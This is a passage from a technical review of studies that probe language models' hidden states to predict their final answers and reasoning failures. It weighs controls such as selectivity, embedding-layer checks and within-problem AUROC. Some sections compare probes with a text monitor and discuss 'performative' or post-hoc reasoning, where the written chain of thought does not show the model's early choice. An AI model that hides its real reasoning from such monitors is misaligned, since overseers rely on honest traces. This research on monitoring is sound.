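*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that a control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best possible model for the task just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't encode a control task's random labels, so any success must come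 from the probe. But a hidden state that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs to look up its random label.

High selectivity also does not rule out correlates that are real but irrelevant. For example, a probe that predicts failure from question length would look highly selective because it does not need to memorise anything.

### The embedding layer as a negative control

Ghosh and colleagues set their checks in advance. They tested five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on six sets of questions, 30 combinations in all. Their probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree with one another more than usual. Predicting disagreement differs from predicting a wrong answer, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

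A combination passed if a probe at some depth reached an AUROC of at least 0.65 and beat both 20 label shuffles and a text classifier that saw only the prompt. A probe on the embedding layer also had to score between 0.40 and 0.60. The shuffle requirement is fairly weak, since 20 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. The embedding requirement is more unusual and can detect errors the others would miss.

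The embedding layer, which comes first, converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table, without using the surrounding text. Chat models receive their prompts in a fixed template, so the last token and its embedding are normally the same for every question. A probe trained on that embedding then gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Information about the question reaches the last token's position only in later layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

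A score far from 0.5 therefore points to a fault in the procedure. For instance, the code may be reading the wrong position or a token of the answer. Ghosh and colleagues dropped one combination that failed with an AUROC of 0.634. It used the only model in the study without chat training, which received its prompts as plain text with no template. Perhaps the last token of the prompt varied from question to question.

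This control works only where the probed token is always the same. In the middle of a trace, one prefix may end in "wait" and another in an equals sign, so their embeddings differ. A probe could then beat chance at the embedding layer without any fault in the code, because the token itself might be informative.

### What a probe learns from final answers

To train most probes for reasoning failures, researchers label each trace right or wrong by its final answer alone and give every prefix of the trace that same label. In the field problem from the previous section, the model began correctly by calling the width w and the length 2w. Its final answer was wrong, so this correct first step would be labelled "failed".

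Suppose ten attempts begin with this same correct step and one of them later fails. The training data then contain ten nearly identical hidden states, one labelled as a failure and nine as successes. If the probe gives all of them the same probability of failure, p, its average penalty is

−0.1 × log(p) − 0.9 × log(1 − p)

This penalty is lowest at p = 0.1. More generally, if a share q of the attempts fail, the derivative of the penalty is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. The probe's best output is therefore the share of attempts that fail from a state like this one.

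Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a probe that minimises this kind of penalty over all possible functions returns the expected success given the hidden state. This expectation equals V(t), the chance that a continuation from the prefix succeeds, only if the hidden state keeps all the information in the prefix that bears on the outcome. They did not test this condition, and they note that states from one token at two layers may omit some of that information. Longer traces also count for more in training, because each step contributes one example.

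A real probe only approximates the expected success, and the size of its error depends partly on the amount of training data. Subhnil and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 100,000 traces, and its predicted chances of success differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.4 for the other. Mishra and colleagues fitted linear probes to 800 examples, and the probes' probabilities were off by an average of at least 19 points for every model and writing style tested. AUROC doesn't measure these errors.

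Expected success is also different from the absence of errors. On a very hard problem, it is low even before the model has written anything that could contain an error. It can stay high after a mistake if the model usually notices and corrects mistakes of that kind. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct can therefore be working as intended when it assigns a high risk of failure to a prefix with no errors. Training a probe to detect the errors themselves requires labels for individual steps, which take much more work to collect.

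## Reading the answer before it is written

In the simplest case, hidden states reveal which answer the model will give before it writes one. A probe for this is trained to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

### A probe, a forced answer and a reader

Boppana and colleagues tried to predict a model's final choice from prefixes of its reasoning. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer. They made each prediction in three ways:

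- A *probe* read the hidden states of the prefix.
- For a *forced answer*, they cut the trace, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token.
- A *monitor*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the prefix and named the option that the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

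The probe was not a plain linear one. An *attention probe* gives each token t in the prefix a score q·h_t, where h_t is the token's hidden state and q is a list of weights learned in training. It then turns the scores into shares:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / (sum of exp(q·h_s) over all tokens s in the prefix)

If three tokens score 0, 0 and 2, the last one gets 79 per cent of the weight. The probe uses these weights to average the hidden states, then applies a linear classifier to the average. This lets it find the informative tokens wherever they are in a trace.

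For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the attention probe matched the model's final choice 88 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe that read one hidden state at a time matched it 32 per cent of the time, barely above the 28 per cent for an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token reliably carries the answer. But the comparison may understate what a linear probe can do, because they tuned the training settings for the attention probe and reused the best ones for the linear probe. The attention probe's own accuracy ranged from 25 to 88 per cent depending on those settings.

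On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were both far more accurate than chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and caught up later. For one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", but say they do not mean to accuse the model of deception.

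On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To measure the contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference in slope near 0 means the monitor's accuracy rose at about the same rate as the other method's.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
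| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, whose differences on GPQA-Diamond are still more than half as large as those on MMLU. The probes were trained only on MMLU, which could have lowered their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answers need no training and show the same pattern.

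The monitor is the weakest part of this comparison because it was instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a clear leaning. A reader who was free to answer could have predicted the model's choice on many recall questions just by knowing the answer. The gap on MMLU therefore shows that the model's text gives no clear early sign of its choice, but a competent reader of the same prefix might still have guessed it.

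### What a probe adds to a forced answer

When the forced answer and the probe disagreed near the start of a DeepSeek-R1 trace, the forced answer more often matched the model's final choice, clearly on MMLU and slightly on GPQA-Diamond. In the same comparison for GPT-OSS, the probe matched the final choice more often on MMLU, and the forced answer did so on GPQA-Diamond. The probe was clearly better only for the small models tested, versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues suggest that cutting off a small model's reasoning puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

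A forced answer counts as behaviour because obtaining it requires no access to hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the hidden states therefore reveal the answer before the model writes it unprompted, but no earlier than a forced answer would.

The probe's main advantage is that it takes less computation to run than forcing answers, because it uses hidden states the model has already computed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* describes an experiment that forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence, so a trace of 200 sentences needed 201 forced answers. The paper describes this as too much computation for routine use and presents an attention probe trained to predict the result instead. Forcing answers at only a handful of points takes much less computation, especially when the answer is a single letter.

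Probes require access to the hidden states and a large set of finished traces to train on. Unlike a forced answer, a probe that chooses among A, B, C and D also cannot handle open-ended questions.

Both methods can reduce computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident and took the probe's choice as the answer. This cut token use by 68 per cent on MMLU while keeping 97 per cent of the original accuracy, and by 33 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) did not use a probe. They forced answers to forecasting questions before any reasoning and used the spread of those answers to decide which questions needed more work. This cut token use by 30 to 47 per cent, also with no loss of accuracy.

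Forced answers also show how abruptly a model can settle on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* covers three open models and only those traces in which reasoning improved the result. In most of these traces, a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. That sentence came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent of the way for a smaller version of GPT-OSS. Altering a fifth of the numbers after it left the smaller GPT-OSS model's answer unchanged in 95 per cent of runs. The answer stayed the same in only 61 per cent when the altered numbers came before that sentence and the reasoning stopped there.

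### Before the reasoning starts

If a model has an answer before it starts to reason, a probe should find it at the last token of the prompt. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for it there in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used five small open models, none specially trained to reason at length, and four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and checking a logical deduction.

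Cox and colleagues' linear probe always read the same token, the colon after "Let's think step by step". This is easier than reading any point in a trace, as Boppana and colleagues' linear probe had to do. For each task, Cox and colleagues took 500 examples, averaged the hidden states separately for attempts that ended in "yes" and in "no", and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They tested the probe on another 500 examples. The table gives averages over the five models.

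| Task | AUROC for the final answer | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer can be read in advance mainly where the model does not need to reason. The averages fit this only roughly, because reasoning helped about as much on sport as on logic. The smallest Gemma model also fits poorly, because its accuracy on logic was 62 per cent with or without reasoning, yet the probe reached only 0.688. Perhaps the model had no stable answer to find in either case.

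An answer that a probe can read this early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a subtly wrong argument, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task, although the probe's AUROC on that task was nearly perfect.

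They also tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model wrote. This steering flipped more answers than steering with random directions of the same length. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gives a flip rate above 50 per cent. That figure needs a baseline, because strong steering in random directions also flipped about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options. Some of the flipped answers came with invented premises, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". The steering also acted on the tokens where the model states its answer, so it may have changed the answer there directly. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, steering had almost no effect, and the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms.

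In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report a similar early signal for a different kind of choice. A linear probe predicted whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning.

### Arithmetic that needs several steps

Problems that the model has to work through look different. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. The models wrote out the steps in a fixed format and were almost always right. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, each on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 with no equations in common with the training set. All the values are single digits, so uniform guessing would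 be right 10 per cent of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on problems like the one above were:

| Value | Steps needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Where accuracy first passes 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | In the equation C = 3 |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | In the equation B = 5 |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | In the equation A = 6 |

Before the reasoning begins, probe accuracy is low even at the best layer and token in the whole problem. Probes can read each value reliably only in the equation that states it, a few tokens before the digit appears. Eight other models showed the same pattern on two-step problems. Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states with those from a different problem. This could change the final answer when done within the reasoning, but had little effect when done within the problem statement.

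Forcing models to answer early gives results that agree with the probes here. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small Qwen models had to answer school mathematics problems after their first step of reasoning. They gave the right answer at that point on fewer than 5 per cent of the problems they eventually solved.

Kudo and colleagues attribute the conflict with Cox and colleagues' results to the choice of task. A model can judge a sentence about sport from memorised facts, but it has to compute the value of A. This limits the use of answer probes for catching reasoning failures, because they give the least warning on problems where the reasoning decides the outcome and the most on questions the model could answer without reasoning.

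### A settled answer or the next word

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They took correct traces in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and read the hidden state just before the first wrong name. One probe predicted the next name and another predicted the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the second 22.1 per cent, where chance was 18.6 per cent.

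The final answer did become readable later in these traces, but only just before the model stated it. A probe identified the answer 18 per cent of the time sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion, and 86 per cent of the time one token before. Han and colleagues cite a similar result from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), where precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end.

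On MMLU, Han and colleagues found the reverse. They trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B and compared them with a baseline that always guesses the most common letter. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe had a margin of 40 points. The early signal that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU therefore probably reflects more than the next word. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and probe all at once, so they cannot say why the two results differ.

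Even a correct early answer may not last. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. The models could often answer correctly straight after the prompt, but their forced answers then got worse, and commitment usually came near the end of the trace. The paper concludes that a test can find information about the answer early on, but that this does not mean the model has settled on it.

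### An early answer is not an early error signal

A probe that predicts a model will choose option B does not reveal whether B is wrong, so it cannot establish on its own that the attempt is failing. If the correct letters are evenly spread and the model has no bias towards any of them, an answer of B is wrong exactly as often as any other answer. A probe that predicts the model's answer perfectly then has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting failure.

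Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, show this without training a probe to find the answer. They asked Qwen3-4B yes-or-no questions about simple sums and made it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they computed

δ = log(probability of ending with "yes") − log(probability of ending with "no")

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 per cent of the two answers' combined probability. The model counted as committed from the first token at which δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, as long as the preference did not reverse before the verdict. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before a program could extract the answer from the text, although an attentive reader might have inferred the answer sooner than the program did.

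In the hardest condition, the model answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly. Eight of its wrong attempts met the definition of commitment, on average about 19 tokens before the answer appeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that δ tracks what the model will say rather than what is true.

Han and colleagues found the same with a trained probe, which mostly predicted the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B got 102 of their MMLU questions wrong. On these, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent. When it missed the model's choice, it predicted the correct answer more often than the one in three expected by chance, which may mean that the correct option was often the model's second choice.

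Some wrong answers are also very stable. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open model advised walking in 194 of 210 attempts at a question where the right answer was to drive. When allowed to reason at length, it was still wrong in 85 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the prompt. A probe that read "walk" at the first token would have predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, without indicating that the answer was wrong.

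An answer probe can still look like an error detector if the model is biased. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". A model says "yes" to all 50 of those and to 20 of the others, so its only mistakes are 20 wrong "yes" answers. If every predicted "yes" is treated as a sign of failure, each mistake scores higher than the 30 correct "no" answers and ties with the 50 correct "yes" answers. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (30 + 25)/80, or about 0.69, even though the probe detects only the answer. Researchers who report that a probe predicts failure should therefore check how well the model's final answer alone predicts it.

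How the probe's reading changes over a trace could be more informative. Kudo and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, their probe had often read the correct value at an earlier token. A change from one value to another might serve as a warning, provided that such changes are less common in successful attempts.

Low probe confidence is another possible warning sign of failure. When a probe splits its probability between two options, the model may not have settled on an answer, and unsettled attempts probably fail more often. This signal would miss any error the model settles on early, and would tend to flag every attempt at a hard question, including those that succeed.

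## Telling a failing attempt from a hard problem

Probes trained on right and wrong outcomes predict failure directly. But models fail more often on hard problems, so a probe that detects difficulty will score well even if it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

### A signal after four tokens

David reports one of the earliest signals in a reasoning trace. He used 1,500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Half came from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem once, always choosing the most probable next token, with a limit of 512 tokens. It solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones.

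David cut the traces at ten points between the 4th and the 512th token. At each cut, a logistic regression used the last layer's hidden states for the final four tokens to predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning and stayed near 0.8 past the hundredth token. David concludes that a model's internal assessment of its own success tends to emerge within a few tokens.

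The success rates allow a rough check on how much of this could be due to difficulty. They imply about 879 right answers, 638 of them to easy problems, and about 621 wrong ones, 112 of them to easy problems. Suppose a score uses no hidden states and is 1 for every easy problem and 0 for every hard one. It orders a random right–wrong pair correctly when the right attempt is at an easy problem and the wrong one is at a hard problem, which has probability 638/879 × 509/621 = 0.595. It ties when both attempts come from the same half of the data, which has probability 0.356. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.595 + 0.178, or about 0.77.

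The probe detected more than whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half. After four tokens, it scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each half, and each problem was attempted only once, so every comparison is between different problems and the scores may still partly reflect difficulty.

David discusses difficulty only to explain why the probe's score falls later in the trace, when the short, easy traces have ended and mostly hard problems remain. The two baselines, the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the prefix, together reached at most 0.59, but neither measures difficulty well. When prefixes are cut at the same token, they all have the same length, so length can't distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

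The 512-token limit raises a further doubt about what the probe predicts. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached the limit, and only about 621 answers were wrong. A trace cut off before it states an answer normally counts as wrong, so many of the failures may be unfinished attempts. David doesn't report how many. If many are, "correct" partly means "finished within the limit", and the length of a solution depends heavily on the problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. On school mathematics problems, 60.6 per cent of a small model's answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers that a program could extract were correct.

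### How a pooled score hides the difference

Some of the right–wrong pairs behind an AUROC consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the rest set an attempt at one problem against an attempt at another. Bulut uses this to split the pooled AUROC into two parts. If λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

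A score computed from the question alone is the same for every attempt at a problem. All pairs of attempts at the same problem are therefore tied, and the score's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well it measures difficulty.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. It solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. That gives ten right attempts, ten wrong ones and 100 pairs. A score that is higher for the easy problem orders them as follows:

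| Right attempt at | Wrong attempt at | Pairs | Credit for correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90, even though the score cannot distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Here λ, the weight on within-problem comparisons, is 0.18. A probe that was perfect within each problem but at chance between problems would reach only 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. Pooled AUROC would rank this probe much lower, although only this probe could pick out the failing attempts at a given problem.

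λ shrinks as the number of problems grows. It is zero when there is only one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, and the pooled AUROC then compares only attempts at different problems. The probe may still use information about the attempt, which would help in those comparisons too, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

To tell a failing attempt from a hard problem, researchers can check whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline, or they can sample several attempts per problem and compute the within-problem AUROC. Sampling need not take much compute. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) describes a design that samples eight answers per question, keeps only the questions with both right and wrong answers, and picks one of each. The results then apply only to questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes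 gets wrong. If a model solves a question 99 per cent of the time, for example, eight attempts will include a failure only about 8 per cent of the time, so the question will usually be dropped.

Other results from early in the reasoning also fail to separate a failing attempt from a hard problem. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of a non-linear probe across the prompt and the reasoning. On seven models, they could predict errors in mathematics almost as well from the first 5 per cent of the reasoning as from all of it. They suggest that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately. But a problem's difficulty is also present from the start, so a classifier that relied on it would show the same pattern. Yuan and colleagues did not control for difficulty in their first-step result either.

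### Holding the problem fixed

Bulut tried both remedies. Bulut *pre-registered* the first test, fixing the analysis before seeing the results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems. The question-only baseline used the official difficulty level, the topic, simple counts from the problem's text and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen measures of the first 512 tokens, such as the model's average uncertainty and how much its hidden state changed from token to token.

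On the test problems, the AUROC rose by 0.026, from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes zero, so the early measures failed the test. But the test covered only 33 attempts at 17 problems, and the interval is wide enough to include gains that would matter. Fifteen summary measures are also much cruder than a probe with a weight for every entry of the hidden state, so this result is weak evidence against probes.

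Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds, using 192,315 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems. Each attempt's score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92 per cent of problems there was only one other attempt, so the score only showed whether that attempt had succeeded. It reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts per question by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917. Bulut notes that papers on probes report scores between 0.79 and 0.95. Difficulty could therefore account for results of that size, but Bulut's test doesn't prove that it does, because the models and problems differ from those in the probe papers. A live monitor couldn't use such a score on a new problem, since it requires other attempts with known outcomes.

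Bulut's strongest evidence comes from repeating David's experiment on data that allow comparison between attempts at the same problem. The data, a public dataset, contain 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the text back through the model to get the hidden states, trained a probe by David's recipe, and tested it on problems outside its training data. The pooled AUROC used eight attempts per problem, while the within-problem AUROC used all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough of both right and wrong answers.

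| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe's pooled score matches David's 0.84, but the probe does no better than chance at telling failing from successful attempts at the same problem. The 95 per cent interval for the within-problem score is 0.466 to 0.527, so any average signal it picks up within problems must be very weak.

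The later pooled scores are harder to reconcile with David's. His probe still scored about 0.8 after a hundred tokens, while the reconstruction had fallen below 0.6 by the sixteenth token. Bulut argues that information about the prompt fades from the latest hidden states as the text grows, but this does not explain why that information lasted so much longer in David's experiment. One possible reason is that David's attempts had to finish within 512 tokens, while the public ones had about 32,000. His probe may therefore have been predicting length as well as correctness, and signs of length may remain readable for longer. The two experiments also used different models.

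A probe trained across problems could miss signs of failure that differ from one problem to the next. Bulut ran two more checks for this after seeing the main results. The first subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, so the probe could learn only from differences between attempts at the same problem. This probe was at chance after four tokens and peaked at an AUROC of 0.556 after 32. The second check trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three of these probes did well after four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. With shuffled labels, the best of the 22 scored up to 0.76, so the weakest of the three is not far above what chance can produce.

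Those three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of the problems, the failing attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. So a probe can occasionally detect a failing attempt very early, but in these data mostly on problems where failure is rare.

The result at the fourth token is also not very surprising, because attempts at the same problem differ only in the tokens the software picks at random, and after four tokens it has made few such choices. If later choices decide the outcome, no probe could predict it that early. The scores after 128 and 512 tokens are more informative, but a trace can run to thousands of tokens, and Bulut's reconstruction did not test for signals beyond the 512th. It also covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model, with each weight stored in 4 bits.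 Bulut acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

Bulut also tested whether the path matters by comparing continuations from a prefix with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model had a prefix that met strict criteria for offering something a fresh attempt did not. Continuing from a long prefix beat starting again in all nine exactly matched comparisons. But in 11 of 13 cases, a fresh attempt with up to 8,192 tokens also succeeded at least three-quarters of the time, so a good start mostly saved tokens for these two models.

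### Evidence that attempts differ

Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it and try again, so a single trace can contain several answers for a probe to assess. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces into segments that each contain one answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of each segment. They allowed the probe a hidden layer, but many of the versions they selected were linear. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the AUROC was above 0.9 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but on only 25 problems.

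A question-only score is the same for an early wrong answer and a later correction in the same trace. Zhang and colleagues' probe may be able to tell them apart, but a pooled AUROC hardly measures this. Their MATH test set had 3,380 answers to 491 problems, about seven each. Seven answers can form at most 12 right–wrong pairs. If every problem had seven answers, at most about 6,000 of the roughly two million right–wrong pairs would come from the same problem, so λ, the share of same-problem pairs, would be about 0.003. Bulut predicts that adding a question-only baseline and a within-problem test would substantially shrink Zhang and colleagues' results. Their data would allow both.

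Most of these probes also check an answer that the model has already written. When Zhang and colleagues tested earlier points on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a segment, 69 per cent halfway and 74 per cent near the end, with a peak of 79 per cent. About 77 per cent of the answers in this dataset were right, so calling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence in an answer reached 85 per cent still cut token use by about 24 per cent, while the model's accuracy went from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. A monitor that only recognised easy problems might also achieve part of this saving.

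Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same question and found a signal before any answer appeared. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a small *looped* model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model made four attempts at each of 1,164 logic questions, and a probe scored attempts from their first 48 tokens, excluding any that had already stated an answer. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, against 0.681 for a baseline that used token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required. Using both raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for the gain just included zero. Within questions, the probe gave the right attempt a higher score than the wrong one in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs, with a 95 per cent interval from 64 to 83 per cent. Difficulty cannot explain this result, since both attempts in a pair are at the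 same question.

The probe seems to detect one kind of failure. In a check made after the main result, Kirin looked at which attempt in each pair stated its answer first. When the wrong attempt did, as in 185 of the 237 pairs, the probe ordered the pair correctly 76 per cent of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it was correct only 52 per cent of the time. This resembles the two problems in Bulut's data on which the failing attempts were unusually short. In both cases, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to answer too hastily. That is a property of the attempt, but a much narrower one than awareness of mistakes. The probe's accuracy may also depend on the task and the model. It ordered 53 per cent of 253 pairs correctly on school mathematics, and 57 per cent of 102 pairs on another version of Ouro. Neither result is clearly different from chance.

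Probes distinguish attempts at the same problem more clearly once the work is finished. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied *diffusion* language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising a partly masked text. Within each task, they compared programs that passed their tests with programs that failed. The best within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. To check that the probe was not just responding to coding style, they also compared programs that differed by a tiny edit, such as changing "<" to "<=". In one model, the probe still separated working from broken versions, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks.

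Miglani and colleagues reported results for the best layer without a separate test set, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. In a comparison on only 19 problems, a measure of the model's confidence scored 0.838, against 0.842 for the probe. Their study still shows that hidden states can carry information about an attempt beyond the problem's difficulty. But they ran the probe on complete programs, so it gave no early warning.

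### Predicting failure from the question alone

Some researchers try to predict success before the model writes anything, so difficulty is what they want their probes to measure. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden states at the last token of trivia questions. Like Cox and colleagues, they took the probe's direction from a difference between averages, here between the average state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. Across six models, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the same direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60.

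Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a question-only baseline on embeddings of the questions from a separate OpenAI model. It beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe did better than the baseline when the topic changed, for example to which country a city is in. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that is not in the question text.

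The poor result on mathematics seems to reflect the probe's training data more than a lack of information. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics. They used the last tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and got an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 0.68 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.67 for the question's length. The probe scored 0.84 for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

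Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared difficulty for human students with difficulty for the model, using competition problems with known student results. Probes predicted how hard students found the problems with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, a probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Difficulty for the model is therefore partly separate from difficulty for people, and a benchmark's official levels only partly control for it.

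A probe trained on mathematics can score 0.84 before the first token of reasoning, the same as David's probe scored after the fourth. David regarded mathematics as a hard case because earlier question-only probes had done poorly on it, citing Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The models and problems differ, so the matching scores may be a coincidence. To show that four tokens of reasoning add anything, David would need to train a second probe on the last token of the same prompts and show that the original probe scores higher.

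Kirin added the hidden state from the end of the prompt to a baseline of token probabilities and facts about the question, which raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709. Adding the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it by another 0.049, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089. Such a gain could still reflect the question's difficulty, because the model may continue to work out how hard the question is while it writes. Only a comparison between attempts at the same question rules out difficulty completely.

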